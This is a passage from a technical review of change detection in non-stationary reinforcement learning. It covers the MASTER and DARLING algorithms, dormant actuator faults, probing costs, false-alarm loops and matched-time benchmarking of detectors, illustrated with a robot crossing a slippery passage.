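18 × (log₂T + 1) × ln(T/δ) × ρ(t),

where δ is the permitted error probability and ρ(t) is the base learner's guaranteed average regret, which Wei and Luo require to be at least 1/√t. With T = 50,000, δ = 1/T and the smallest permitted ρ, the threshold at the end of the run is 29. It falls below 1 only in runs of more than 450 million rounds. Real base learners have much weaker guarantees, which is how Gerogiannis and colleagues arrive at the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes mentioned earlier. A designer could use smaller constants, but the proof would no longer apply.

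Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. Independent coin flips determine when MASTER starts the short learners. To bound the time from a change until a short learner starts, the proof assumes that each flip has a fixed chance of starting one. But it considers only flips before the next restart, and earlier flips influence when that restart comes. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that this dependence alters the probabilities and so invalidates the regret bound, and they see no easy repair.

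A proof that handles the flips in order might still overcome this objection. The flip for a learner that would start in round t cannot affect anything before round t, so the absence of a MASTER restart before then should be independent of that flip. The excessive thresholds are a more serious problem in practice because they make the method useless as a detector, whether or not the theorem is correct.

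### DARLING: scheduled probing and a full restart

Gerogiannis and colleagues' own method, DARLING, monitors rewards and transitions directly. It can be added to any standard learning algorithm:

1. In most episodes, the learner chooses the actions and updates its policy as usual.
2. At regular intervals, DARLING schedules a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. It uses these data only for detection and never passes them to the learner.
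3. For each state, action and step of the episode, it updates a record of rewards and the yes/no records described earlier, one for each possible next state.
4. After each new entry, a generalized likelihood ratio test checks the record for a change in its average.
5. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING resets the learner and deletes all the detection records at the end of the episode.

Probing provides data on actions that a good learner would avoid. It also costs reward. If the robot chose between "forward" and "full throttle" at random on the dry floor, a crossing would take 26.7 steps instead of 16. DARLING limits this cost by probing rarely at first and more often after each restart. After k − 1 restarts, the share of probing episodes is

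√(kSAH)/(2√T ln²T),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING's dynamic regret is of order √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors, if the base learner is good enough. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. For this second proof, they divide the run into equal periods and construct pairs of environments that differ only in what follows one action in one state at one step. They choose the combination of state, action and step that the algorithm is expected to try least often. The KL divergence between the data from the two environments is then so small that the algorithm cannot reliably tell them apart, so it must do badly in at least one.

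The upper bound has the same √(NT) form as the bound for an agent that knows every change point, so detection adds only logarithmic factors. MASTER's bound for tabular problems, if it holds, is larger by a factor of H.

DARLING's result assumes that random actions reach every state at every step with at least some minimum probability, and that changes are far enough apart for the tests to collect enough data. The first assumption cannot hold when there are infinitely many states, so Gerogiannis and colleagues extend the method to problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features. In these problems, DARLING needs to monitor only d suitable state-action pairs at each step, and its regret is of order d√(H³NT).

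The guarantee is also informative only when changes are rare. An agent can lose at most H per episode, so the bound √(SAH³NT) exceeds the largest possible total loss once N exceeds T/(SAH), even without its constants and logarithms. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, this limit is about 62 changes in 50,000 episodes.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five tabular and five linear benchmarks, running each for 50,000 episodes. The environment changed at random times, on average about 9, 76 or 659 times per run depending on the setting. DARLING earned the highest total reward in every setting with abrupt changes, and it also did well when the environment drifted gradually. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in the tabular problems.

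It is less clear that detection produced these results. With the threshold used in the experiments, a yes/no record needs at least 14 entries before it can raise an alarm, even if an outcome goes from impossible to certain. In the example with 20 states, the formula gives about one probing episode in 1,850 before the first restart, and each adds at most one entry to a given record. The first alarm therefore could not come until after episode 24,000, and DARLING could restart at most twice in the run. DARLING probes more often in larger problems, but in the hardest setting the changes were only about 76 episodes apart on average.

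DARLING outperformed other methods for changing environments, such as scheduled restarts and MASTER. Much of its lead may come from its base learner, which has a better regret guarantee than the base learners of several of those methods. Running the same base learner without the detector would show how much the alarms contributed.

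## Changes the detector misses and alarms without a change

After the leak, the robot switches to the detour and no longer visits the passage. Suppose someone then repairs the pipe and the floor dries. The passage again takes 16 steps, compared with 20 for the detour, but the robot collects no data there, so even a more sensitive detector would miss the change. From then on, the robot takes four more steps than necessary on every trip.

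### Dormant changes

Kiet and Binh, in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. A change is dormant under a policy if the states and actions that the policy produces have exactly the same probability distribution with the change as without it. The reason is visible in the formula for the evidence that n steps of data contain on average:

KL(data with the change || data without it) = n × Σ d(s) π(a|s) KL(s,a)

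Here d(s) is again the share of steps that start in state s, π(a|s) is the policy, and KL(s,a) measures how much the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. When the floor dries, KL(s,a) is 0.099 nats for "forward" in the passage. But the robot takes no steps there, so the total is zero for every n, and neither rewards nor prediction errors can reveal the change.

Kiet and Binh are mainly concerned with faulty actuators. Suppose a fault multiplies every command to one motor by 0.35. If the policy always sends that motor a command of zero, the motor still receives zero and the fault has no effect. The fault matters only when a new task needs the motor, and by then there may be little time to find it.

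### Testing for a hidden fault

Their remedy is to test the unused parts before the next task arrives:

1. Designers work out how the machine responds to a short test pulse on each actuator, both when it is healthy and when it has a known fault. The difference between the two responses is the fault's signature.
2. During operation, the agent chooses the pulse that should most reduce the risk to future tasks per unit of cost.
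3. It subtracts the healthy response from the observed one and measures how closely the remainder matches the signature.
4. It sorts this score into one of five categories and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each actuator, or none, is faulty.
5. If the category is more likely under a fault than in a healthy machine, the agent also uses the exact size of the response to estimate how much of the actuator's effectiveness is left.
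6. After an alarm, it runs up to two more test movements to refine both estimates.
7. For each possible task, it scales up the commands to the weakened actuator and predicts the return. It deploys this policy if a cautious lower bound on the return is high enough, and otherwise uses a fallback.

In the last step, the agent multiplies the command by E[G]/E[G²], where G is the actuator's remaining effectiveness, so the scaling depends on how sure the agent is about G. When it is certain that half the effectiveness is left, it doubles the command. When it thinks the actuator is equally likely to be healthy or at half effectiveness, the factor is only 0.75/0.625 = 1.2, because doubling a healthy actuator's command would overshoot badly. For a 10% error rate, the lower bound is the predicted return minus three standard deviations.

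Kiet and Binh tested the method on six simulated robots. In 80% of the trials, one unused actuator lost 65% of its effectiveness. The agent then had an average of five chances to send a pulse before the new task arrived. The table shows the share of faults detected.

| Robot | Actuators that might fail | Kiet and Binh's method | Best competing method | Random pulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99% |
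| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 88% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75% | 33.5% | 8.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77% | 30.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24% | 3.5% |

Five pulses cannot cover all 16 actuators. The alarm threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, so detecting 16.5% of faults on Humanoid is not much better than guessing. The method found more faults with more time, averaging 20% over the last four robots in the table with two chances to test, 48% with four and 69% with six.

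The method also earned the highest return on four of the six robots. Its largest gain was on Hopper, where it scored 0.994 out of 1 against 0.892 for the best competitor. Both methods detected the same share of faults on Hopper, so the gain probably came from a better estimate of how severe each fault was.

The lower bounds are less reliable than intended. In one set of tests, the return fell below its bound 15.4% of the time instead of 10%. On two simulated walkers with fault severities missing from the calibration data, the rate was 26.7%, even though the agent used the fallback in 64% of cases. Kiet and Binh state that the bounds are not formal safety guarantees. The method also assumes that at most one part has failed and that designers know what its failure looks like. It cannot distinguish mild faults from noise.

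### The price of looking

Even when a change is not dormant, the policy that earns the most may produce little evidence of it. Chen and colleagues show this with a simulated shop with room for five items. They compare the policy Q-learning found for the demand before the change with one that refills the shelves completely every day. The table gives the average detection delay in days, with false alarms in at most about 1% of runs.

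| Average daily demand | Full shelves | Policy learned for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 19 | 175 |
| Rises from 2 to 3 | 63 | 344 |
| Falls from 4 to 1.8 | 96 | 228 |
| Falls from 3 to 1 | 49 | 165 |

As in Banerjee and colleagues' shop, sales don't show the full demand once the shelf is empty. If demand follows a Poisson distribution and its mean rises from 2 to 4, each day's sales provide 0.25 nats of evidence with two items in stock and 0.67 nats with five. With less stock, more levels of demand produce the same sales figure, and merging outcomes in this way never increases the divergence between the old and new distributions. Sales from full shelves are therefore at least as informative as sales from any other stock level, whatever the old and new demand. This argument applies to detectors that monitor sales. Chen and colleagues' detector monitors rewards, so their claim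 that changes are always detected fastest with full shelves relies on simulations.

Keeping the shelves full is expensive, so the agent fills them only when its score passes a lower, "suspicious" threshold, as in Banerjee and colleagues' method. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, this cut the average delay from 227 days to 145. It also recovered a third of the reward that the agent lost after the change because it didn't know when the change had happened. In a larger shop with room for seven items, it recovered 42%.

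Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, also choose a policy to support detection, but the agent never acts on it. Because the agent is still learning, two batches of data come from different policies, and their average rewards may differ even in a stable environment. The test therefore estimates from each batch how well the chosen policy would have done, using importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories that this policy would produce more often. If the environment has not changed, both estimates have the same expected value.

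The third policy has to be close to both of the others, or a few trajectories get very large weights. Canonaco and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of its Rényi divergences from the two, each in the form that equals the average squared weight. When the set of actions is finite, the best third policy chooses each action in a given state with probability proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the action's probabilities under the other two policies. If the robot used "forward" half the time in one batch and 90% of the time in the other, the third policy would use it 79% of the time. In a simple one-state problem, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 4.6% of the time with the best third policy and 17% with a badly chosen one. The method does not reduce the agent's reward, but it cannot find dormant changes, because reweighting old data does not provide evidence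 about actions the agent never took.

While the robot is using the detour, it can detect that the floor has dried only by trying the passage. A CUSUM designed for the change from wet to dry needs about 9.21/0.099 = 93 visits to raise an alarm, or nearly six dry crossings. Suppose the floor stays wet for 1,000 trips, and the robot tries the passage on one trip in m. It loses 6.7 steps on each try while the floor is wet. After the floor dries, the robot needs about 5.8m trips to detect the change and loses four steps on each of those trips that it makes by the detour. The total loss is lowest at about one try in 17 trips, when the robot loses 390 steps on tries while the floor is wet and 370 on detours after it dries. Trying the passage saves steps overall if the floor then stays dry for more than about 190 trips.

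No schedule avoids this loss. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) proves this with a problem much like the robot's. One action always has a loss of 1/2, like the detour. The other has a loss of 1 at first but may switch to 0. Over B steps, an agent that tries the second action about √B times adds about √B/2 to its loss. If it tries much less often, it leaves gaps of about √B steps, and a switch at the start of a gap adds a similar amount.

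Algorithms that do very well in a stable environment are especially vulnerable to missed changes. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, show that if a policy's regret grows only logarithmically in a stable environment, its regret can reach the order of T/log T when the environment changes. Such a policy tries inferior actions only about log T times in T steps. For T = 50,000, that is around 11 tries, ignoring constant factors, thousands of steps apart. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) concludes that an agent needs no extra exploration if its learning algorithm already tries inferior actions about √(T log T) times, or around 740 times for the same T.

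Two refinements reduce the exploration needed to detect changes. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) explores often just after a restart and then less and less until the next alarm, so the designer can set the rate without knowing the number of changes. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) restricts forced exploration to a set of actions chosen so that any detectable change affects at least one monitored record. For example, if a leak always wets the whole passage, the robot needs to test only one cell.

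Occasionally the agent can detect a change without taking extra actions to check for one. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that keeps a machine's output steady while learning how the machine responds. Control effort is not penalized in this problem, so the ideal controller removes all variation in the output except unpredictable noise. Extra variation then indicates a change. This works only for changes that disturb the output during normal operation, and the drying of the passage is not such a change.

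### When a test can cause an accident

Kiet and Binh give the agent a fixed penalty for each step of a test pulse. That is reasonable for wear and lost time but not for accidents. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of falling on each wet crossing. With one try in 17 trips, it makes 59 wet crossings before the floor dries, and the chance of at least one fall is 45%. If a fall is as bad as 10,000 steps, the floor would have to stay dry for about 1,700 trips to make up for the search, so staying on the detour is probably better.

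Gentler tests are safer but provide less evidence. In the driving simulation that Kiet and Binh used, each steering or braking pulse cancels itself out over 16 steps, so the car should end up close to its original course. On three of the simulated robots, reducing the pulse strength from 0.25 to 0.10 raised the average error in the estimated effectiveness from 0.19 to 0.26. Random actions, which Gerogiannis and colleagues use for probing, are unsuitable wherever a single wrong action can do serious damage. A separate sensor or a supervised test at low speed is safer.

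### Slow drift

If the reference window moves along behind the test window, the detector misses a slow drift because both windows include it, as in the passage that gets wet over 4,000 steps. The sign of this is that each window matches the one before it but not the data from when the agent learned its policy.

Keeping a fixed reference from that time solves this problem. With 2,000 visits in the reference window, 200 in the test window and a threshold that gives one false alarm per 1,000 checks on average, the robot would typically raise an alarm after about 2,200 steps. The detour becomes the faster route after 2,000 steps, so the alarm comes soon enough.

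Canonaco and colleagues tested gradual changes on a simulated pendulum. Their method detected a disturbance that grew over 20 learning iterations after 4.3 iterations on average, and one that grew more slowly, over 30 iterations, after 4.8. It detected both in all 50 runs. But the method compares batches ten iterations apart, and both disturbances grew a lot in that time. A drift lasting thousands of iterations would be much harder for it to detect.

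### Changes that come too quickly

A detector also fails when the environment changes again before the detector has collected enough data about the previous change. BADA's scores fell for this reason when changes became frequent. Suppose the passage alternates between wet for three trips and dry for three. The CUSUM needs nearly three crossings to detect the leak, so the alarm comes just as the floor is about to dry.

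| Strategy | Average steps per trip |
|---|---|
| Always know the condition of the floor | 18 |
| Always take the detour | 20 |
| Always take the passage | 21.3 |
| React three trips late | 23.3 |

An agent that reacts three trips late uses the passage whenever it is wet and the detour whenever the passage is dry, so it does worse than one that never reacts. An agent has this problem if the new statistics are already out of date when it checks them after an alarm. If no sensor can detect whether the floor is wet, the best remedy is to stop reacting and always take the detour, which has the better average.

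Gradually discounting old rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Garivier and Moulines's analysis of this method allows for a period after each change in which the estimates may be so poor that the agent keeps choosing an inferior action. The total loss from these periods grows in proportion to the number of changes.

### A hidden variable

False alarms become more common when the state leaves out a variable such as the robot's load. Suppose the floor is always dry, but a loaded robot has the same transition probabilities as an unloaded robot on the wet floor. If the robot carries a load on a random half of its trips, a 5% test with two windows of 200 visits raises a false alarm about 13% of the time.

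A load missing from the agent's state causes slides to cluster within particular trips, while the long-run averages stay the same. Adding the load to the state, or a measurement that reflects it, such as motor current, fixes this. If the statistics are stable once the agent separates loaded from unloaded trips, the environment has not changed.

Without such a measurement, the agent can try to infer the load from the transitions. Each slide triples the odds that the robot is loaded, and each advance multiplies them by 0.75. A loaded crossing provides about 3.2 nats of evidence, which typically turns even odds into about 25 to 1. But by then the robot has reached the far end and no longer needs to choose a route.

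Chen and colleagues mention that one can treat the current environment as a hidden state if the transition probabilities and the distribution of change times are known. A change point is then the moment when a hidden variable that rarely changes takes a new value. The practical difference from other hidden variables is how long each value lasts, so an alarm is useful for a leak that lasts for weeks but not for a load that changes on every trip.

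### A daily cycle

If cleaners wet the floor for six hours every evening and the robot makes one trip an hour, a good detector will raise an alarm soon after cleaning starts and another soon after the floor dries. Both alarms are correct, but the agent learns nothing new from them after the first few days. Alarms at the same times each day are a sign of this kind of recurring change.

The agent can add the time of day to its state and learn to take the detour in the evening, which saves 40 steps a day. But if it keeps separate statistics for each of the 24 hours, it gets only one crossing a day for each hour and would take about three days to detect a leak that started in the morning. If it only distinguishes the six wet hours from the 18 dry ones, it can detect the leak in about three hours. A window that covers exactly one day also avoids the repeated alarms, but it reacts more slowly and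 the agent can't use it to choose a route for a given hour.

### Other agents that are learning

When several agents share an environment, each of them is part of the others' environment. If b is another agent's action and π_other is its policy, the first agent experiences the transition probabilities

P(s'|s,a) = Σ_b π_other(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b).

These probabilities change as the other agent learns, even if the building and the floor stay the same. Suppose a second robot starts using the passage and blocks the first on a quarter of its steps. On a dry floor, the first robot's chance of advancing falls from 0.80 to 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, the same as after the leak, and its chance of sliding back falls from 0.05 to 0.04. A crossing now takes 21.3 steps, so the detour is faster and the alarm is justified. But the second robot may change its route again next week, perhaps in response to the first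 robot's decision.

The other agents are probably causing the change if the statistics shift while those agents are updating their policies and settle when they stop. If the agent can log what the others do, it can count outcomes separately for each combination of actions. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also mention methods that model the other agents' behaviour and training methods that use information from all agents.

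Their own experiment shows how hard it is to monitor agents that are still learning, although they changed the task or the reward rather than a teammate's policy. A detector that monitored the smoothed return raised alarms about as often after the change as before it. It raised about 300 false alarms before the change, then 286 extra alarms afterwards in one scenario and 296 in the other.

These false alarms may come mainly from smoothing the returns rather than from learning. The same detector raised almost none on unsmoothed returns from the same kind of training. Smoothing replaces each return with the average of the last eight, so neighbouring values share seven of their eight episodes and move up and down together. The detector's test treats the values as independent, so a run of high or low values looks like a change.

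Monitoring the variability of the smoothed return avoided most of these false alarms, but the result depends heavily on the settings. In the colour-change scenario, the mean detection delay was 262 episodes with an eight-episode average, 674 with a five-episode one and 1,100 with a ten-episode one. When the variability measure kept no memory of earlier values, the detector missed the change in all three runs. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared these settings on the same three runs they used for the final result, so that result may be too optimistic.

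### When one false alarm causes the next

An alarm usually changes what the agent does, and this changes the data. If the detector can't separate the agent's behaviour from the environment's, a single false alarm can start a loop. Suppose the robot on the dry floor records pairs of states without the action:

1. A few unlucky slides cause a false alarm.
2. The agent starts exploring again and uses "full throttle" half the time.
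3. As shown earlier, its pair statistics then look exactly as they would after the leak.
4. About 77 steps later, the detector raises another alarm, and the agent starts its exploration over.

Collecting a fresh reference window doesn't end the loop if the robot is exploring while it fills the window. When exploration ends, the statistics shift back to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and a detector designed for that change raises an alarm about 93 steps later. Each crossing also takes 10.7 steps longer than necessary during exploration, so a reward monitor would seem to confirm that something is wrong.

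Probing can have a similar effect. In Chen and colleagues' shop, the detector compares rewards earned with full shelves against an average from the old policy. Filling the shelves raises holding costs, which can push the score towards an alarm even if demand hasn't changed. They tuned the final threshold to keep false alarms at about 1%, which requires a simulator or a long record.

The most direct remedy for these loops is to count outcomes separately for each state and action. If that is impossible, the agent can keep its behaviour nearly constant while it monitors. Canonaco and colleagues reduce the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.00001 during monitoring so that successive policies stay close together, and restore it after an alarm. Gerogiannis and colleagues take the detector's data only from episodes with random actions. The learner's updates do not affect the agent's behaviour in those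 episodes, so they cannot trigger the next alarm in this way.

Alarms that cluster after policy updates and stop when the agent freezes its policy are the sign of a loop. The agent can also confirm each alarm on fresh data before it changes anything. A second 5% test on 200 new visits would reject about 95% of the robot's false alarms. If the leak is real, the robot loses about 50 steps by waiting.

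## How well detectors perform in controlled tests

Researchers usually test a detector by running a trained agent in a simulator, introducing a fault at a known step and checking whether the detector's score rises. The result depends heavily on what they compare the score with, and in one common type of test a detector can do well without responding to the fault.

### Three measures of performance

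The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the change is higher than a randomly chosen score from normal operation, with ties counting as half. A detector no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

The robot can score each visit to the passage with the log ratio from its CUSUM, which is highest for a slide and lowest for an advance. A wet-floor visit scores higher than a dry-floor visit about 34% of the time, and the two tie just over half the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.34 + 0.26 = 0.60. If the robot adds up the scores of 20 visits, the AUROC rises to about 0.93.

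AUROC does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate, usually 95%. They set the threshold just low enough to catch 95% of the scores from after the change, then measure the share of normal scores that also exceed it. For the robot, 39% of the normal 20-visit totals exceed this threshold. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 may therefore be unusable if it has to catch nearly every change.

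The detection delay depends on the threshold. If there is no alarm before the episode ends, researchers often record the rest of the episode as the delay, so an average close to that limit means the detector missed most of the changes. A very short delay can also mislead, because the detector may be raising alarms all the time. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) tested detectors based on prediction error in seven simulated environments. The average delays were about 5 to 7 steps, but the detectors also raised alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps. On the pole-balancing cart, the false-alarm rate was 18% and the delay after a change in dynamics was 6.8 steps, longer than the 5.6 steps that independent random alarms at the same rate would take on average.

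### Comparing late scores with early ones

Danesh and Fern calculated AUROC within each episode, labelling every step before the fault as normal and every step after it as abnormal. Average AUROCs were 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in dynamics and 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) and *DEEDEE* used the same labelling. This method conveniently gets both normal and abnormal scores from one episode, but the abnormal steps always come later, so the AUROC cannot separate the effect of the fault from the effect of time.

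Many detectors' scores rise during an episode even when nothing changes. As an extreme example, a "detector" that only counts steps since the start would score every step after the fault higher than every step before it. Its AUROC would be 1, although it uses no information about the environment. Starting the fault at a random step does not solve the problem, because the abnormal steps in each episode still come after the normal ones.

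*OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, avoids this with matched-time testing. For each run with a fault, the researchers produce a twin run with the same random seed and no fault, then compare the two runs' scores at the same steps after the fault starts. If the fault starts at step 166, for example, they compare the score at step 300 with the twin's score at step 300. The step counter gives identical scores in both runs, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

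The researchers tried this on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with one trained policy, eight detectors and nine kinds of fault. One detector estimates how quickly similar trajectories diverge, a quantity related to the Lyapunov exponent in chaos theory. Its average AUROC fell from 0.90 with the older method to 0.54 with matched times. The average for PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models described earlier, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

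The team also scored unchanged runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. The Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on this imaginary fault, and five others had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Another detector, which estimates how common each state is, had an AUROC of only 0.38 because its scores tended to fall over time. The older method would underrate such a detector.

It is unclear how much this affects earlier rankings. *DEEDEE*, for example, reports an average lead of about 5 percentage points for a detector that uses just two statistics. One of them is the mean of the last ten readings, which can easily drift during a normal landing or walk, so the lead might differ in a matched-time test.

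Matched-time testing also has a limitation, because the two runs drift apart after a real fault. If the fault makes the spacecraft touch down earlier, a detector that responds to ground contact will give higher scores than in the twin run, even if it detects nothing about the dynamics. The researchers deliberately count such consequences as part of the fault's effect. This is reasonable for a general alarm, but it means that a high AUROC does not show that the detector has found a change in the transition probabilities. For a stuck actuator, the best detector on LunarLander, with an AUROC of 0.92, estimates how common each state is and uses neither actions nor transitions.

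### The design of the ACTI study

Mittag and colleagues followed their *OOD-RL-Bench* with a larger study of 15 detectors. It covered LunarLander, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. In each environment, they trained ten policies and then froze them. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes per policy and used separate sets of 20 episodes to learn the usual score at each step, set the alarm thresholds and run the tests. They treated each policy as one observation in the statistics because episodes from the same policy are not independent.

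The team fixed the severity of every fault before running any detector, so that researchers couldn't choose the levels at which their own method looks best. They used a pilot policy to measure how much each fault altered the data, then set five levels at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve. They excluded a fault from an environment if, for example, a stronger setting made the simulation unstable or had a clearly smaller effect than a weaker one.

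Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 qualified, but only four faults qualified in all six environments. The original plan required at least six such faults. When the team could not reach six, it lowered the minimum to four. It did so before seeing any detector results, so the change could not have been chosen to favour a particular method.

The study introduced a detector called Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). It works as follows:

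1. A forward network learns the probability q_f of the next state, given the current state and action. A backward network learns the probability q_b of the current state, given the next state and the same action.
2. At each step t, the detector computes the contrast

   i = ln q_f(s'|s,a) − ln q_b(s|s',a).

3. It measures how far this is from normal, z = |i − μ(t)|/σ(t), where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the contrast at step t of normal episodes.
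4. The final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps.

The idea comes from physics, where the difference between a process and its time reversal is a measure of irreversibility.

The subtraction was meant to cancel out difficulty common to both directions, but with exact probabilities it would cancel too much. By Bayes' rule,

ln P(s'|s,a) − ln P(s|s',a) = ln P(s'|a) − ln P(s|a),

where P(s|a) is the share of steps with action a that start in state s, and P(s'|a) is the share that end in s'. The transition probability has disappeared, and only the frequencies of the two states remain. In the middle of the slippery passage, all cells are about equally common, so the contrast would be zero whether the robot advanced, stayed or slid back, and ACTI would miss the leak. With the forward model alone and the same comparison with normal, the robot's average score would rise from 0.77 on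 the dry floor to 1.13 on the wet one. ACTI's networks only approximate the true probabilities, so the cancellation is incomplete in practice.

### Results of the ACTI study

The table shows averages over the four faults that qualified in every environment, weighting each environment equally. All AUROCs and false-positive rates use matched times.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
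|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Prediction error of a single network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER (statistics of recent readings) | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Disagreement among networks | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| CUSUM on states | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

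The CUSUM in this comparison adds up how far each reading lies from its normal average, so its low score is weak evidence about the robot's CUSUM, which uses transition probabilities.

ACTI's lead over PEDM was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. For the strongest faults, the lead was about 0.01 to 0.02. ACTI was also about 127 times faster, at 1.7 microseconds per transition. However, ACTI averages its score over 20 steps, while PEDM scores each step separately. At medium severity, this averaging alone raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, about as much as its overall lead. With the same averaging, PEDM might close much of the gap.

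Including the action in ACTI's models raised the AUROC by only 0.010, although it also shortened the delay by about six steps. In a pilot with a single policy and no matched times, the AUROC gain had appeared to be 0.09, nine times as large.

The backward model had no demonstrated benefit. A forward-only version with the same calibration and averaging had an AUROC 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that could be chance. It also raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner and did slightly better on a related measure that reflects how many alarms are correct. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version.

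Comparing each score with its usual value at the same step added 0.009 to ACTI's AUROC and cut its detection delay by 16 steps, but did not fully remove the effect of time. When the researchers repeated the test with imaginary faults in runs where nothing had changed, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, still appeared to find a change. However, all 15 detected real faults better than chance when the times were matched, so time alone does not explain their scores.

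The delays are shorter than they would be in practice. For almost all the detectors, about 5% of normal steps exceeded the alarm threshold. In a 1,000-step episode, that is about 17 steps with a false alarm before the fault starts. If alarms occurred independently at random at this rate, the first one after the fault would come 20 steps later on average, compared with 11 for ACTI. An agent that revises its policy after every alarm would need a much higher threshold, which would lengthen the delays.

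### Faults that change the transitions

The headline averages mostly reflect sensor faults, which are three of the four faults tested: random noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, and a sudden shift in all readings. The researchers added these to the recorded data after each run, so the policy never received the corrupted readings and the simulated machine moved as usual. Only the fourth fault, a stuck actuator, changes how the machine responds to commands.

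Scaled dynamics and gradual drift are the faults most like a slippery floor. Under scaled dynamics, the simulator multiplies every change of state by a constant. Under gradual drift, this factor grows over hundreds of steps. Both faults qualified only in LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout. Strong versions made the three robot simulations unstable. Another fault, which changes the dynamics only for certain actions, qualified in Acrobot and Breakout. The next table shows matched-time AUROCs, averaged over the five severity levels.

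| Environment and fault | PEDM | ACTI without actions | Simple statistics of recent readings | CUSUM on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, scaled dynamics | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Acrobot, scaled dynamics | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Acrobot, gradual drift | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Acrobot, certain actions only | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
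| Breakout, scaled dynamics | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Breakout, gradual drift | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Breakout, certain actions only | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Full ACTI performed about the same as the version without actions, scoring 0.81 and 0.72 on the two LunarLander faults in the table and 0.96 on scaled dynamics in Acrobot. No detector was consistently best. PEDM did very well on scaled dynamics in Acrobot, but in Breakout it scored far below a detector that uses only averages, spreads and step-to-step differences. The CUSUM on states was close to chance on LunarLander and gave changed runs lower scores than unchanged ones in several other cases.

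The single-policy tests in *OOD-RL-Bench* also included these faults. PEDM had the highest AUROC on all three but rarely raised an alarm in time. The episodes ended 334 steps after the fault began, so a delay of 334 steps means the detector raised no alarm.

| Fault in LunarLander | PEDM's AUROC | PEDM's false-positive rate at 95% detection | PEDM's delay | Delay of the fastest detector | AUROC of the fastest detector |
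|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled dynamics | 0.93 | 17% | 297 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Gradual drift | 0.87 | 49% | 326 | 81 | 0.80 |
| One action only | 0.64 | 88% | 334 | 146 | 0.47 |

PEDM was slow because its threshold was the highest score in normal validation data. Most scores after the fault were higher than the twin's but still below that threshold. In the ACTI study, a looser threshold gave PEDM a delay of 12.5 steps, though mostly on sensor faults. Nasvytis and colleagues also found a long delay despite a high AUROC when they added a severe, constant error to a simulated robot arm's actions. PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, but with a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, it took an average of 192 steps to raise an alarm in episodes of about 200 steps.

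The severity of the fault matters as much as the choice of detector. PEDM's AUROC of 0.93 on scaled dynamics is for changes of state 2.2 times their normal size. *OOD-RL-Bench* also reports weaker versions:

| Increase in each change of state | PEDM's AUROC |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.88 |
| 120% | 0.93 |

These five values average 0.79, the same as PEDM's average for this fault in the ACTI study. At the weakest level, PEDM's score separates the runs about as well as a single visit to the passage separates a wet floor from a dry one.

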